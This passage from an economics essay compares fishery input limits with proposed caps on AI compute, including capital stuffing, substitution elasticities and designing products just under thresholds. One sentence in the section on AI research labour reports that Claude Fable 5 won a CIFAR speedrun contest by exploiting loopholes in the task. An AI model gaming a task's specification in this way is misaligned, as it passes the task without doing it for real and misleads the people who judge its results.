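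A-units did not measure nets. Kompas, Grafton and colleagues (2009), in *Development of methods and information to support the assessment of economic performance*, show that average headrope length rose through most of the 1990s while A-units fell. The headrope runs along the top of a trawl net's mouth, and a longer one generally lets the boat sweep a wider strip of seabed.

Kompas, Che and Grafton (2004) tested how this substitution affected trawlers' efficiency, which they measured by comparing each trawler's catch with the estimated maximum for its inputs. Trawlers with more hull and engine capacity, which the rule restricted, were more efficient, while those with longer headropes, which it did not restrict, were less efficient. In the banana prawn part of the fishery, trawlers averaged 75.1 per cent of that maximum in 1994 but only 68.2 per cent six years later.

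Creep alone would not explain why boats with longer nets did worse, so this is fairly good evidence of capital stuffing. The timing fits less well, because efficiency fell while the overall limit was constant, not while the government was tightening it. According to Jarrett's figures, the total stayed at about 53,800 A-units from 1993 to 2000. Owners may have needed several seasons to re-equip, but other changes in those years could also have contributed.

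Owners also took advantage of the A-unit formula. Some fitted engines with a lower power rating to free units for the compulsory surrender. Trawlers built in the 1990s had more fishing power than most of the old ones, but Jarrett notes that they counted for considerably fewer units.

In 2000 the regulators replaced A-units with units of headrope length and cut the amount of gear by about 15 per cent. They cut the permitted headrope by another 25 per cent in 2002 and again in 2005. Kompas and colleagues expected owners to respond by enlarging their boats and engines, which the rules no longer limited. Engines did become more powerful in the following years, although that might have happened anyway. Four-net rigs, banned in 1987, also spread after the regulators allowed them again in 2006 for owners who gave up 10 per cent of their gear units.

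The 1987 ban shows how hard it can be to distinguish capital stuffing from creep. Kompas and colleagues found that fishing power recovered within four years, and they cite this as an example of how quickly such limits fail. But at the fishery's long-run rate of creep, about 3.6 per cent a year, boats would make up a 13 per cent loss in four years without any special effort to get round the rule. The quick recovery is evidence of capital stuffing only if the ban reduced fishing power by much more than 13 per cent.

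Owners kept some of the gains from a smaller fleet, at least for a time. The average trawler's return on boat capital rose from −2.1 per cent in 1989–90 to 27 per cent in 1997–98. High prawn prices, cheaper fuel and low interest rates helped, but Jarrett argues that individual boats could not have earned as much in a larger fleet.

### How much of the free input makes up for a cut

Whether owners can undo a limit depends on how well unrestricted inputs can replace the limited one. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising owner raises the ratio of unrestricted to limited input when the limited input's relative price rises by 1 per cent. An elasticity of zero means the two are used in fixed proportions, like hulls and keels, while an elasticity above one means they replace each other easily.

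Deacon, Finnoff and Tschirhart (2011) use a production function in which this elasticity is constant. Leaving aside the size of the fish stock, it has the form

output = [s × L^r + (1 − s) × F^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

In this function, L is the limited input, F is the free input, s is the weight of the limited input in production, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 1, the formula becomes L^s × F^(1−s).

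Take equal weights, so that s = 0.5, and start with both inputs at 1, which gives an output of 1. The regulator then halves L. At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, and restoring output requires

0.5 × √0.5 + 0.5 × √F = 1

The solution is F = 1.67, so owners need 67 per cent more of the free input. At an elasticity of 1, they need to double it. At 0.5, no amount fully restores output. In that case, doubling the free input brings output back to 80 per cent of its old level, and a tenfold increase brings it to 95 per cent.

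The table adds two other elasticities, which come from an actual fishery. Its last column assumes that both inputs cost the same per unit.

| Elasticity | Output if the free input doubles | Free input that restores output | Total cost at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 113% | 1.67 | +9% |
| 1.388 | 107% | 1.79 | +14% |
| 1 | 100% | 2 | +25% |
| 0.5 | 80% | no amount | – |
| 0.177 | 58% | no amount | – |

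If vessel owners can easily substitute other inputs for the limited one, they restore their catch at little cost to anyone, and the limit fails. As substitution gets harder, restoring the catch costs them more. If the substitutes are poor enough, owners cannot restore it, and the limit holds. A regulator who wants to restrain the catch should therefore limit an input that has poor substitutes.

The regulator should also choose an input that matters a great deal in production. If the limited input has a weight of only a quarter, then even at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, owners can make up for halving it by using 50 per cent more of everything else.

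Deacon, Finnoff and Tschirhart's simulation of the Alaskan pollock fishery uses an elasticity of 0.177 for the period before the fleet formed cooperatives and 1.388 for the period after. The cooperatives gave their members agreed shares of the catch, so boats no longer had to race one another for it. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.177 means that owners could not make up for a cut of more than about 14 per cent in the limited input. At 1.388, they could make up for a cut of half by using 79 per cent more of the free input.

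The elasticity can therefore change with the rules and is not a fixed property of boats and nets. A likely reason here is that a boat in a race already fishes as hard as it can and has little room to use more of any input. Without the race, the owner can fish more slowly, spread the work over a longer season or change the gear. An official who measured the elasticity during the race would have concluded that limiting capacity was a fairly tight control, which would have been wrong for the same fleet a few years later.

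### What the salmon boats could substitute

Economists disagreed for years about how easily fishers could substitute one input for another. In 1979, James Crutchfield argued that boats use their inputs in effectively fixed proportions, while Anthony Scott saw plenty of scope for substitution. Dupont (1990), in *Input Controls in a Fishery*, addressed the question with a survey of 245 British Columbia salmon boats from the 1982 season. The fleet had four kinds of boat: seiners and gillnetters, which use different types of net; trollers, which use hooks and lines; and gillnet-trollers, which use nets and lines.

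Dupont argued that the usual elasticities are misleading in a regulated fishery because they assume that owners can choose the amount of every input. She instead used the elasticity of intensity, which is the percentage change in an unrestricted input when the limited input, here tonnage, rises by 1 per cent. It is negative if the two inputs are substitutes and positive if owners use them together. These figures are on a different scale from the elasticity of substitution and cannot be used in the function above.

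| Free input | Seiners | Gillnet-trollers |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | −0.010 | 0.452 |
| Fuel | 0.336 | 0.571 |
| Gear | −0.425 | 1.608 |

If a seiner had 10 per cent less tonnage, its owner would use about 4 per cent more gear and 3 per cent less fuel, with practically the same crew. The owner of a gillnet-troller with 10 per cent less tonnage would use less of every other input, including 16 per cent less gear. The tonnage limit therefore worked on gillnet-trollers, because their owners had no substitute for a bigger hull. Owners of trollers could also substitute other inputs for tonnage, as seiner owners could, but owners of gillnetters could not. *Testing for Input Substitution in a Regulated Fishery* (Dupont 1991) also reports substitution for two of the four vessel types.

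Dupont judged that the limit had failed overall because seiners landed 38 per cent of the fish, although they made up only 8 per cent of the fleet. However, the evidence on seiners comes from only 21 boats, and the standard error on the gear figure is 0.251, so the true value could plausibly be zero.

Her 1989 paper estimated what each kind of waste cost. It started with the fishery's actual rent in 1982, which was negative, then simulated a series of better fleets that would take the same total catch.

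| Fleet | Rent in 1982 (C$ million) | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Actual fleet | −38.7 | – |
| Without redundant boats | 14.1 | 49% |
| Also with the best tonnage for each boat | 35.5 | 20% |
| Seiners only, with the best tonnage | 69.4 | 31% |

The first step removes 1,004 of the 4,528 boats. The second lifts the tonnage limits, and Dupont treats the resulting gain as the amount that had been lost to input substitution. The third changes the mix of boat types. The government had in effect reserved part of the catch for each type, which kept expensive boats in business. Trollers lost money in every simulation.

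Dupont ranks fleet composition as the largest source of lost rent and redundant boats as the second, but the stepwise figures put redundant boats first. The size of each step depends on the order of the steps, so the ranking of those two shouldn't be given much weight. Substitution comes last either way, and she concludes that Canadian regulators had concentrated on the least important of the three problems.

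Even the 20 per cent attributed to substitution is probably too high. The average gillnetter measured 6.1 tons, but its most profitable size was 1.7 tons. The average seiner measured 23.9 tons, and its most profitable size was 21.5. An upper limit on tonnage cannot have made these boats too large, yet they account for about C$10.8 million of the C$21.4 million that the fishery gains in the second step. Only the trollers were far below their most profitable size, at 9.2 tons against 21. So only about a tenth of the total gain could reflect owners working around the tonnage limit. The estimates of the most profitable sizes are also imprecise, and Dupont could not rule out that they were the same as the actual sizes.

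Her results do not mean that capital stuffing is always a minor problem. They come from one season, more than a decade after the tonnage limit took effect, and her simulations hold the technology of each type of boat constant. She also counts as redundancy any boat the fleet no longer needed because others had become more powerful, although capital stuffing may have helped to make it redundant.

### Wasted cost and excess catch

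Dupont assumes that the regulator sets the total catch for the year, so all of her simulated fleets land the same amount of salmon. A more powerful boat can take fish from other boats but cannot increase the fleet's catch, so everything she measures is wasted cost. Deacon, Finnoff and Tschirhart also measure wasted cost in a fishery with a cap on the total catch, and the redundant capital that Pearse and Wilen found is a cost too. None of these studies shows that a fleet caught more fish than the regulator intended.

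Many licence limits were meant largely to stop fishermen spending too much on catching the fish that other rules allowed, not to prevent overfishing. Rettig reports broad agreement in the United States that licence limits could not prevent overfishing by themselves, but that older tools such as closed seasons and gear rules often could. Salmon stocks in British Columbia continued to decline in the 1970s, but this is weak evidence that powerful boats had made an effort limit ineffective, because salmon runs vary greatly with conditions in rivers and at sea. Rettig also mentions cases in which managers misjudged the season and too few adults returned to spawn.

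Only a fishery restrained mainly by limits on effort can show that the catch itself escaped control, and the Northern Prawn Fishery was one. It limited boats, hulls, engines and gear, and had closed areas and seasons, but it did not cap the total catch. By 1986 the brown tiger prawn had declined so far in the western Gulf of Carpentaria that too few adults seemed to be left to replenish the stock, and government scientists recommended an immediate 25 per cent cut in effort. By the end of the 1990s, after the buybacks and the compulsory surrender, the fleet was overfishing both species of tiger prawn. Jarrett attributes this to uncontrolled growth in effective effort under the A-unit system. Kompas and colleagues likewise conclude that the rules were neither conserving the prawns nor controlling the catch.

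These two accounts are the best evidence in this literature that an effort limit failed to contain fishing mortality, but neither separates capital stuffing from creep. Jarrett also blames poor enforcement, since officials could not check hull sizes and engine power at sea at a reasonable cost. The conclusion about mortality applies only to tiger prawns. Catches of banana prawns depend heavily on rainfall, and Kompas and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that fishing effort affects their later abundance. The fall in efficiency from 75.1 to 68.2 per cent comes from the banana prawn fishery and again measures waste.

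Although the salmon studies measure substitution more carefully, the tiger prawn fishery is the closer precedent for a cap on compute, because no second rule would limit the capability of the models. In British Columbia, owners who got round the tonnage limit made the same salmon more expensive to catch, whereas developers who replaced compute with other inputs would get more capable models as well as higher costs. A low elasticity of substitution measured today would not be a safe guide to a capped industry, since developers who can still buy more chips have had less reason to look for substitutes.

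## What can replace training compute

Just as a trawler owner with a small hull could buy more net, a developer whose training runs have reached a cap has at least five substitutes: researchers who find better algorithms, better data, more compute when the model is in use, training on a stronger model's answers, and further training of a model it already has. A rule that counts only the original training run doesn't restrict any of these. Some of them need large numbers of chips, though, so a cap on hardware could restrict those.

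### Better algorithms and better data

Researchers replace compute by finding methods that need less of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. This rate is towards the low end of estimates for language models, and it leaves out gains that appear only in larger models or in practical tasks.

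Finding such methods usually takes compute as well as people. Researchers test most ideas by training one model with the new method and another without it. A laboratory therefore needs research compute for experiments in addition to the training compute for the models it releases.

Better data lets a model learn more from each FLOP. Developers remove duplicated pages from web text, for example, so that the model does not train on the same passage many times. Gundlach and colleagues credit better data with a factor of three in their accounting. Filtering text can take little compute, but developers also use existing models to write new training material, which takes inference compute. Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of high-quality data among the possible bottlenecks on AI progress, so this substitute may run short.

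### More compute for each answer

A trained model often does better if it works longer on a question. It can reason at greater length, or make many attempts and keep the best one. If a model solves a problem on 5 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, at least one of 50 will succeed 92 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts work well where answers are easy to check, as with computer programs and mathematical proofs, but they don't help with a problem that the model never solves.

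*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates the trade with hypothetical numbers: a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass takes only 10²⁴ if the model can use more compute for each answer. A better guide to the real size of the effect is the estimate, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, that the move to reasoning models was worth about ten times more training compute.

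A model trained with less compute needs more compute each time someone uses it. In Ansari's example, if each answer took an extra 10¹⁵ FLOP, a hundred billion answers would use up all the compute saved in training. A company with a billion users would reach that total after a hundred answers per user. A small group of misusers who wanted only a few dangerous answers would use far less, so inference is a much better substitute for training compute for them than for a company with a mass-market product.

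### Distillation and further training

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. There seems to be no reliable public figure for how much compute this saves. Someone has to train the stronger model first, so distillation helps followers catch up more than it advances the frontier. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a slowdown in the United States would therefore also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies distil from would be less capable. A compute cap on all developers would likewise make distillation gradually less useful, although developers could still distil from models trained before the cap.

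Further training starts from a finished model. In fine-tuning, the developer trains that model on a smaller set of specialised examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems and the developer strengthens whatever led to success. Ansari cites a list of ways to stay under a training threshold, which also includes reusing components of existing models and enlarging a model after training it.

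The gains from further training and from longer reasoning are hard to separate because developers introduced them together. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning. The timing suggests that these two substitutes contributed to the acceleration, but they may not explain all of it, because compute budgets were also growing.

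### Which substitutes still need chips

| Substitute | Compute it needs | Effect of a cap on each training run | Effect of a cap on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | From almost none to very large experiments | Stops only experiments above the cap | Limits the number and size of experiments |
| Better data | Little for filtering, more for generating | None | Limits generated data |
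| Inference | More with every answer | None | Limits it directly |
| Distillation | Enough to run the teacher and train the student | Limits how strong new teachers can be | Also limits the copying |
| Further training | Little for fine-tuning, often much for reinforcement learning | Depends on whether the rule adds it to the original run | Limits it directly |

A cap on hardware would affect all five to some extent. It would have the least effect on improvements to algorithms and data that need little compute, and owners could also get more compute from the same chips by running them for longer.

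A regulator could instead try to count every use of compute that improves models. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap on "capabilities R&D", which covers experiments, generating and filtering data, training, and the company's own use of models for any of these. Their illustrative company uses 64 per cent of its compute for this work and 19 per cent to serve customers. They roughly estimate that holding capabilities R&D to 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems improving AI systems ever faster) by a year. They expect a one-year delay to be too short by itself.

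The wider definition closes several gaps. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model's practice attempts are technically inference, so a rule about "training" might miss them, but Larsen and Dean count them. Their cap would let ordinary customers buy as much inference as they liked, so someone would have to tell that inference from the computing the cap covers. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only in data centres where nobody was trying to disguise it.

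In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) treat work that uses very little compute as negligible when defining what a cap should count. This makes auditing easier, but it is safe only if such work contributes little to progress, which depends on how well researchers can do without compute.

### Can researchers replace research compute?

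*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, the same measure that economists apply to boats and nets. Its data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year.

The method relies on prices. Suppose wages rise relative to the price of compute. A company that can easily exchange one for the other will buy much more compute per employee, and a company that needs them in fixed proportions will barely change. In symbols,

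ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour very good substitutes.

They then tried a second version, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models and not simply FLOP. The number of such experiments a company can afford is

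E = x × K/T

where T is the compute used to train its released models and x allows for learning from smaller tests. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, x is 1,000. With this change, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the standard error is 0.18, so the result is consistent with zero. Extra researchers would then achieve nothing without extra experiments.

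Both estimates are based on the same purchases. The price of a FLOP fell steeply relative to wages, and the companies bought far more compute per employee, so they appear to have substituted compute for labor. But the largest models grew faster than compute became cheaper, so the price of one full-size experiment rose faster than wages. The companies kept paying for experiments anyway, which looks like a need to use compute and labor in fixed proportions.

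The difference matters a great deal for a cap. The next table shows the factor by which labour would have to rise to keep algorithmic research at the same pace after a cut in compute. It uses the production function from the fisheries examples, with equal weights for labour and research compute. The two middle rows come from Whitfill and Wu's checks on their first version.

| Estimate of σ | Labour needed if compute falls by half | Labour needed if compute falls by 90% |
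|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (first version) | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 1.49 (data from 2020 on) | 1.8 times | 3.7 times |
| 0.89 (different compute prices) | 2.1 times | 24 times |
| 0 (second version) | no amount | no amount |

The first three rows give similar answers for a moderate cut in research compute, but for a deep cut the answer depends almost entirely on the elasticity. The top row should not be taken too literally. At an elasticity of 2.58, about three times the labour would make up for having no research compute at all, which is hard to believe of a field that learns by experiment.

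Whether an elasticity near zero helps a regulator depends on the kind of cap. In the equation for E, a cap on the size of training runs holds T down. If the company can still buy chips, K keeps growing, and so does the number of full-size experiments it can run. A cap on training runs would therefore relieve the bottleneck, while a cap on hardware would not do so automatically. Under a hardware cap, though, a company could still train smaller models for release and use the chips for more experiments. To slow algorithmic research in this version, a regulator has to limit research compute relative to the size of the models.

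Researchers could also respond by raising x, which means learning to predict full-size results from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, which is reasonable for a period when compute was plentiful, but a cap would give developers a strong reason to raise it.

The data are too weak to choose between the versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of full-size experiments is therefore constant by assumption. Training compute is also on both sides of the second regression, so the estimate of σ reflects only whether headcount moved with relative prices after controlling for training compute. The regression's R² of 0.98 is mostly due to this overlap.

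Other data in the estimate are rough too. The headcounts include product and operations staff, many of the wage figures come from job postings and salary websites, and the authors had to guess which chips some companies were using. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but the change from 2.58 to 0.89 crosses one, which changes the conclusion from substitutes to complements.

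The second version seems closer to how large laboratories work, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable past improvements gained their advantage at large scale. But its data are worse. A regulator should not rely on either number.

### How much compute past inventions took

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked more directly at how much compute researchers had used to develop particular innovations. Barnett listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, that went into two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP of every model trained for the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

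Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of FLOP. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers didn't need to train a whole model to check that it still worked. Some still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across chips, used almost no FLOP but ran on hardware with the combined speed of about 50 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. A cap of eight H100s would have stopped that work, but a cap on FLOP would not have.

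Barnett then asked how many of the innovations could have been developed under various compute caps. A limit equal to GPT-2's training compute or a limit of eight H100s, both extremely strict by current standards, would each have ruled out only about half. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival states.

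The count gives every innovation equal weight, but weighting them by importance probably would not make the caps look more effective. The Transformer, which accounts for much of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to develop, a fiftieth of GPT-2's training compute. Its inventors used a single machine with eight chips, which together were about a hundredth as fast as eight H100s. A strict cap might still have prevented the later discovery of how much better the Transformer becomes at large scale.

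The same may not hold for future inventions. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the FLOP used grew 2.53× a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Hardware speed grew 2.14× a year. If these trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will use 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A cap at GPT-2's level would be 500 times too low for it. Barnett therefore thinks caps near the projected 2028 levels might slow algorithmic progress, although they would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

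Researchers' growing use of compute does not prove that they need more of it. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5× a year since 2024, almost the same rate as the growth in use. Researchers may have run larger experiments simply because they had more chips.

Barnett notes that published papers mostly describe the experiments that worked. Researchers also use compute on failed ideas, early exploration and later tests at full scale, so finding an innovation could take much more compute than the total for the published experiments. A cap would then be more effective than it appears from the count. Barnett also notes that researchers at leading laboratories had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier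 and look for inventions that need little compute, which would make the cap less effective.

Barnett does not estimate the size of either effect. The failures seem particularly important, because a laboratory that tries twenty ideas to find one good one has to pay for all twenty. But the fisheries record would lead a regulator to expect adaptation.

The study also covers only pretraining, and only methods that appear in open models. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic may have other methods that took far more compute to develop. Even so, the results are a problem for Westover and Sheffield's rule that work using little compute is negligible, because a definition based on compute could miss a quarter of innovations like these.

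### AI systems as research labour

If labour can replace compute, its supply matters. Training a human researcher takes years, but a laboratory can run as many copies of an AI model as its chips allow. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from about 1 per cent in March, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at a time, though none of the work was fully autonomous. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* bases the estimate on ratings by the company's own models. The share of work Claude leads does not measure how much faster the research goes.

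Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also credits AI with part of his laboratory's recent progress and its faster launch schedule, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In an interview published on November 29, 2026, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design, train and debug their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. More frequent releases do not necessarily mean faster progress, and an interview remark is weaker evidence than a measurement.

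Early evidence from July 2026 suggests that AI agents can do the engineering in AI research but still struggle with other critical parts of it. A second model, working with different supporting software, failed in the same ways. Epoch AI's test of whether AI could do its own staff's work offers only indirect evidence about inventing algorithms. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate the organisation.

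Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has succeeded on a smaller and better-defined problem. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image-recognition network to 94 per cent accuracy as fast as possible on a single chip. Fable produced the best result, although it exploited loopholes in the task. Problems like this give a clear score after a short run, which may suit current models better than open-ended research, and a compute cap would hardly restrict work on them.

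Together, these results suggest that AI has made the engineering part of research much easier and the rest only somewhat easier. That could change quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

Faster labour does not speed up progress in proportion, because experiments still take compute and time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift the company had observed, or about 40×. If progress rises as a power of labour speed, the exponent is about 0.43 on the first estimate and 0.19 on the second. Both estimates are judgements rather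 than experimental results.

Even a doubling of the pace of algorithmic progress would halve how long a cap lasts. If algorithmic efficiency had been tripling every year and began to advance twice as fast, it would grow 9× a year. A cap set at a tenth of the dangerous level would then last about one year instead of 2.1.

Unlike human researchers, AI researchers run on chips. A cap on training runs would not count the compute they use, but under a cap on hardware, a developer would have to divide the same chips between AI researchers, their experiments and the training of new models. The hardware cap would still restrict developers less over time, because better algorithms let each chip do the work of more researchers.

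### Depleted stocks and better models

Overfishing thins the stock, so each boat earns less. This eventually limits fishing effort, although the fishery is badly damaged in the process. AI research has the opposite feedback, because a more capable model is a better research assistant and can help find the next improvement that replaces compute.

Research also has a form of depletion, which economists call "fishing out". Researchers can discover each idea only once, and they tend to find the easy ones first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives removing duplicated text from training data as an example of a gain that developers have already used up. Unlike a caught fish, however, a discovered algorithm remains available for developers to use.

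Cunningham and colleagues combine the two feedbacks in one number. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and let ε be the percentage by which the yearly addition to A rises when A is 1 per cent higher, with human labour and compute held fixed. Fishing out lowers ε, and help from better AI raises it. If ε is constant and those inputs stay fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(ε − 1), so it rises as A grows if ε is above one and falls if ε is below one.

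Suppose algorithms are improving by 3× a year. By the time they are ten times as efficient, progress will have slowed to 2× a year if ε, the strength of the feedback, is 0.8, or accelerated to 5.7× a year if ε is 1.2. A modest difference in ε therefore determines whether a fixed cap on compute loosens more slowly or more quickly each year.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, and say it has been rising. On this rough estimate, a developer with fixed compute and staff would, for now, see its algorithmic progress slow.

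Tadepalli reaches a less reassuring result with a more detailed model of AI labour. In this model, progress accelerates only if AI becomes able to do more research tasks and each unit of compute supplies more research on the tasks AI can already do. The rate of return on each must exceed one. The central estimates are 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second, which ranges from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerated without more compute or people in 49 per cent of the simulations. That share ranged from zero when efficiency improved slowest to 85 per cent when it improved fastest.

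The model holds the stock of chips fixed, as a strict hardware cap would, but leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so 49 per cent may be too high for a developer under such a cap. In both studies, the estimated feedback is close enough to the critical level that either a slowdown or an acceleration under a cap is plausible.

If AI eventually did all of the research, labour would no longer be scarce. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes such a scenario from Anthropic, in which compute alone limits the pace of progress. A cap on training runs would then leave most research effort unrestricted, while a cap on total hardware would restrict the AI researchers themselves. The hardware cap would do so even at Whitfill and Wu's higher elasticity, because the labour that replaced experiments would also need chips.

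## Designing to the threshold: vessel length limits and chip export controls

A cap on hardware must define which hardware it covers, for example every chip above a certain speed. A manufacturer can then sell a chip slightly below that speed. This is designing to a threshold, where the regulated party changes the product so that it only just complies with the rule.

Input substitution, where a firm uses more of whatever the rule leaves free, can happen under any limit, while designing to a threshold requires a specific cutoff and leaves a cluster of products on the permitted side. Boat owners often do both by building exactly as long as the law allows and then adding width. Both practices are legal, unlike evading the limit. Salmon gillnet boats in Alaska's Bristol Bay may be at most 32 feet long, but McIntosh (2025), in *32-Foot Overall Length Limitation on Bristol Bay Salmon Net Fishing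 Vessels*, reports broad recognition that some are longer.

### Alaska's 58-foot seiners

The best-documented length limit applies to the boats that catch Alaskan salmon with purse seines, nets that close around a school of fish. The U.S. Bureau of Fisheries restricted these boats to 58 feet in the mid-1920s, according to National Fisherman's *Is 49 the new 58*. The current state law, reproduced in FindLaw's *Alaska Statutes Title 16. Fish and Game § 16.05.835* (2025), defines length as the straight-line distance between the ends of the boat and does not limit width or depth.

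In *The 58 foot law did not limit fleet capacity*, a submission arguing for repeal, Kapp gives the dimensions of several boats and estimates tonnage by multiplying length, width and depth in feet by 0.0067.

| Year built | Length (feet) | Width (feet) | Depth (feet) | Tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1940 | 58 | 14.5 | 6.4 | 36 |
| 1966 | 58 | 17 | 7.5 | 50 |
| 1979 | 58 | 19 | 9 | 66 |
| 1981 | 58 | 22 | 10.5 | 90 |
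| 2008 | 58 | 25 | 12.5 | 121 |
| 1989 | 73 | 23 | 9.8 | 110 |

The 2008 boat has more than three times the volume of the oldest one, and more volume than the 73-footer. Kapp picked these examples to make a case, but the trade press describes the same trend. MarineLink reports that the typical steel 58-footer widened from 22 to 26 feet in about twenty years.

Boats could have grown without any rule, so their shape is better evidence of a response to the rule than their size is. The oldest boat's width was 25 per cent of its length and the 2008 boat's was 43 per cent, while the 73-footer's was 32 per cent. Kapp quotes an unnamed builder as saying, "We built an 85-footer that's only 58 feet long." A wider hull burns more fuel because it pushes more water aside. Regulators later let owners extend their boats beyond 58 feet with a bulbous bow, an underwater bulge that reduces drag.

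State records also show boats clustering at the 58-foot limit. *Vessel Length, Horsepower, Fishing Participation and Diversification among Alaska's Salmon Purse Seine* (Iverson and Farrington, 2010) found that fewer than 10 per cent of the active seiners in Southeast Alaska measured 58 feet between 1978 and 1993, but about half did by 2008. Average engine power more than doubled in four of the state's six seine fisheries over the whole period.

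Some of the shift in length may come from the records. The definition of length on the licence form changed in the mid-1990s, and many permit holders, perhaps those with the smallest boats, had stopped fishing. Iverson and Farrington still think the boats did get longer. The rise in horsepower could partly be ordinary technological creep.

This record is strong evidence that the rule failed to limit the size of boats, but much weaker evidence that it failed to limit fishing, because it doesn't show how much more fish the boats could catch. Kapp argues that a seine's success depends on the crew's skill with the net, and that a large boat can be a handicap because it drifts faster in the wind. Kapp wants the limit repealed, but the argument is plausible. Salmon managers also open and close the season according to how many fish have escaped upstream to spawn, so a bigger hold does not by itself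 raise the total catch.

### Adding a second measurement

The obvious fix is to limit width as well as length. In 2009 the regional fishery council considered this for Pacific cod boats in the Gulf of Alaska, where owners had also been building very wide 58-footers. The proposal allowed one foot of width for every three feet of length, or about 19 feet for a 58-footer, and exempted existing boats.

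The US National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) advised against the proposed limit on vessels' width relative to their length. Its *Vessel Capacity Limits in the Gulf of Alaska (GOA) Fixed Gear Recency* (2009) warns that owners might build boats just under the new ratio, or improve their engines, gear and navigation equipment instead. The proposal also attached the width allowance to the licence rather than the boat, so the owner of a 58-foot boat that was 22 feet wide could buy the licence of a 70-foot boat, which would allow a width of 23.3 feet.

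Width is also harder to check than length. An inspector can measure length at the dock, but measuring width accurately requires putting the boat in dry dock, and Alaska had only three or four certified surveyors. Even length had caused enforcement disputes, which led NMFS to redefine it in 2001, but owners still got under the limit by removing bulwarks (the raised sides above the deck) and fitting detachable bowsprits.

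FAO's *Measurement Issues* cites a survey in which marine architects said a 50-foot boat could be altered to act like a 70-foot one. Other regulators have tried to measure several dimensions together. The same paper describes a British unit of capacity, calculated as length × breadth in metres plus 0.45 × engine power in kilowatts. A composite measure makes it harder to add uncounted capacity, but owners can still trade one component for another, as prawn trawler owners in Australia did with hulls and engines.

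Britain also has a cluster of fishing boats just under 10 metres long, because longer boats face much tighter catch restrictions. In *Development of Stability and Loading Information for Small Fishing Vessels*, Deakin plots the dimensions and engine power of the small-boat fleet and finds large, powerful "rule beaters" at that length. Some work offshore with heavy trawls and are probably more vulnerable than larger boats doing the same work, yet they were exempt from stability checks. Deakin mentions a proposal to set the boundary for those checks by length × width × depth.

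### A boat just inside two limits

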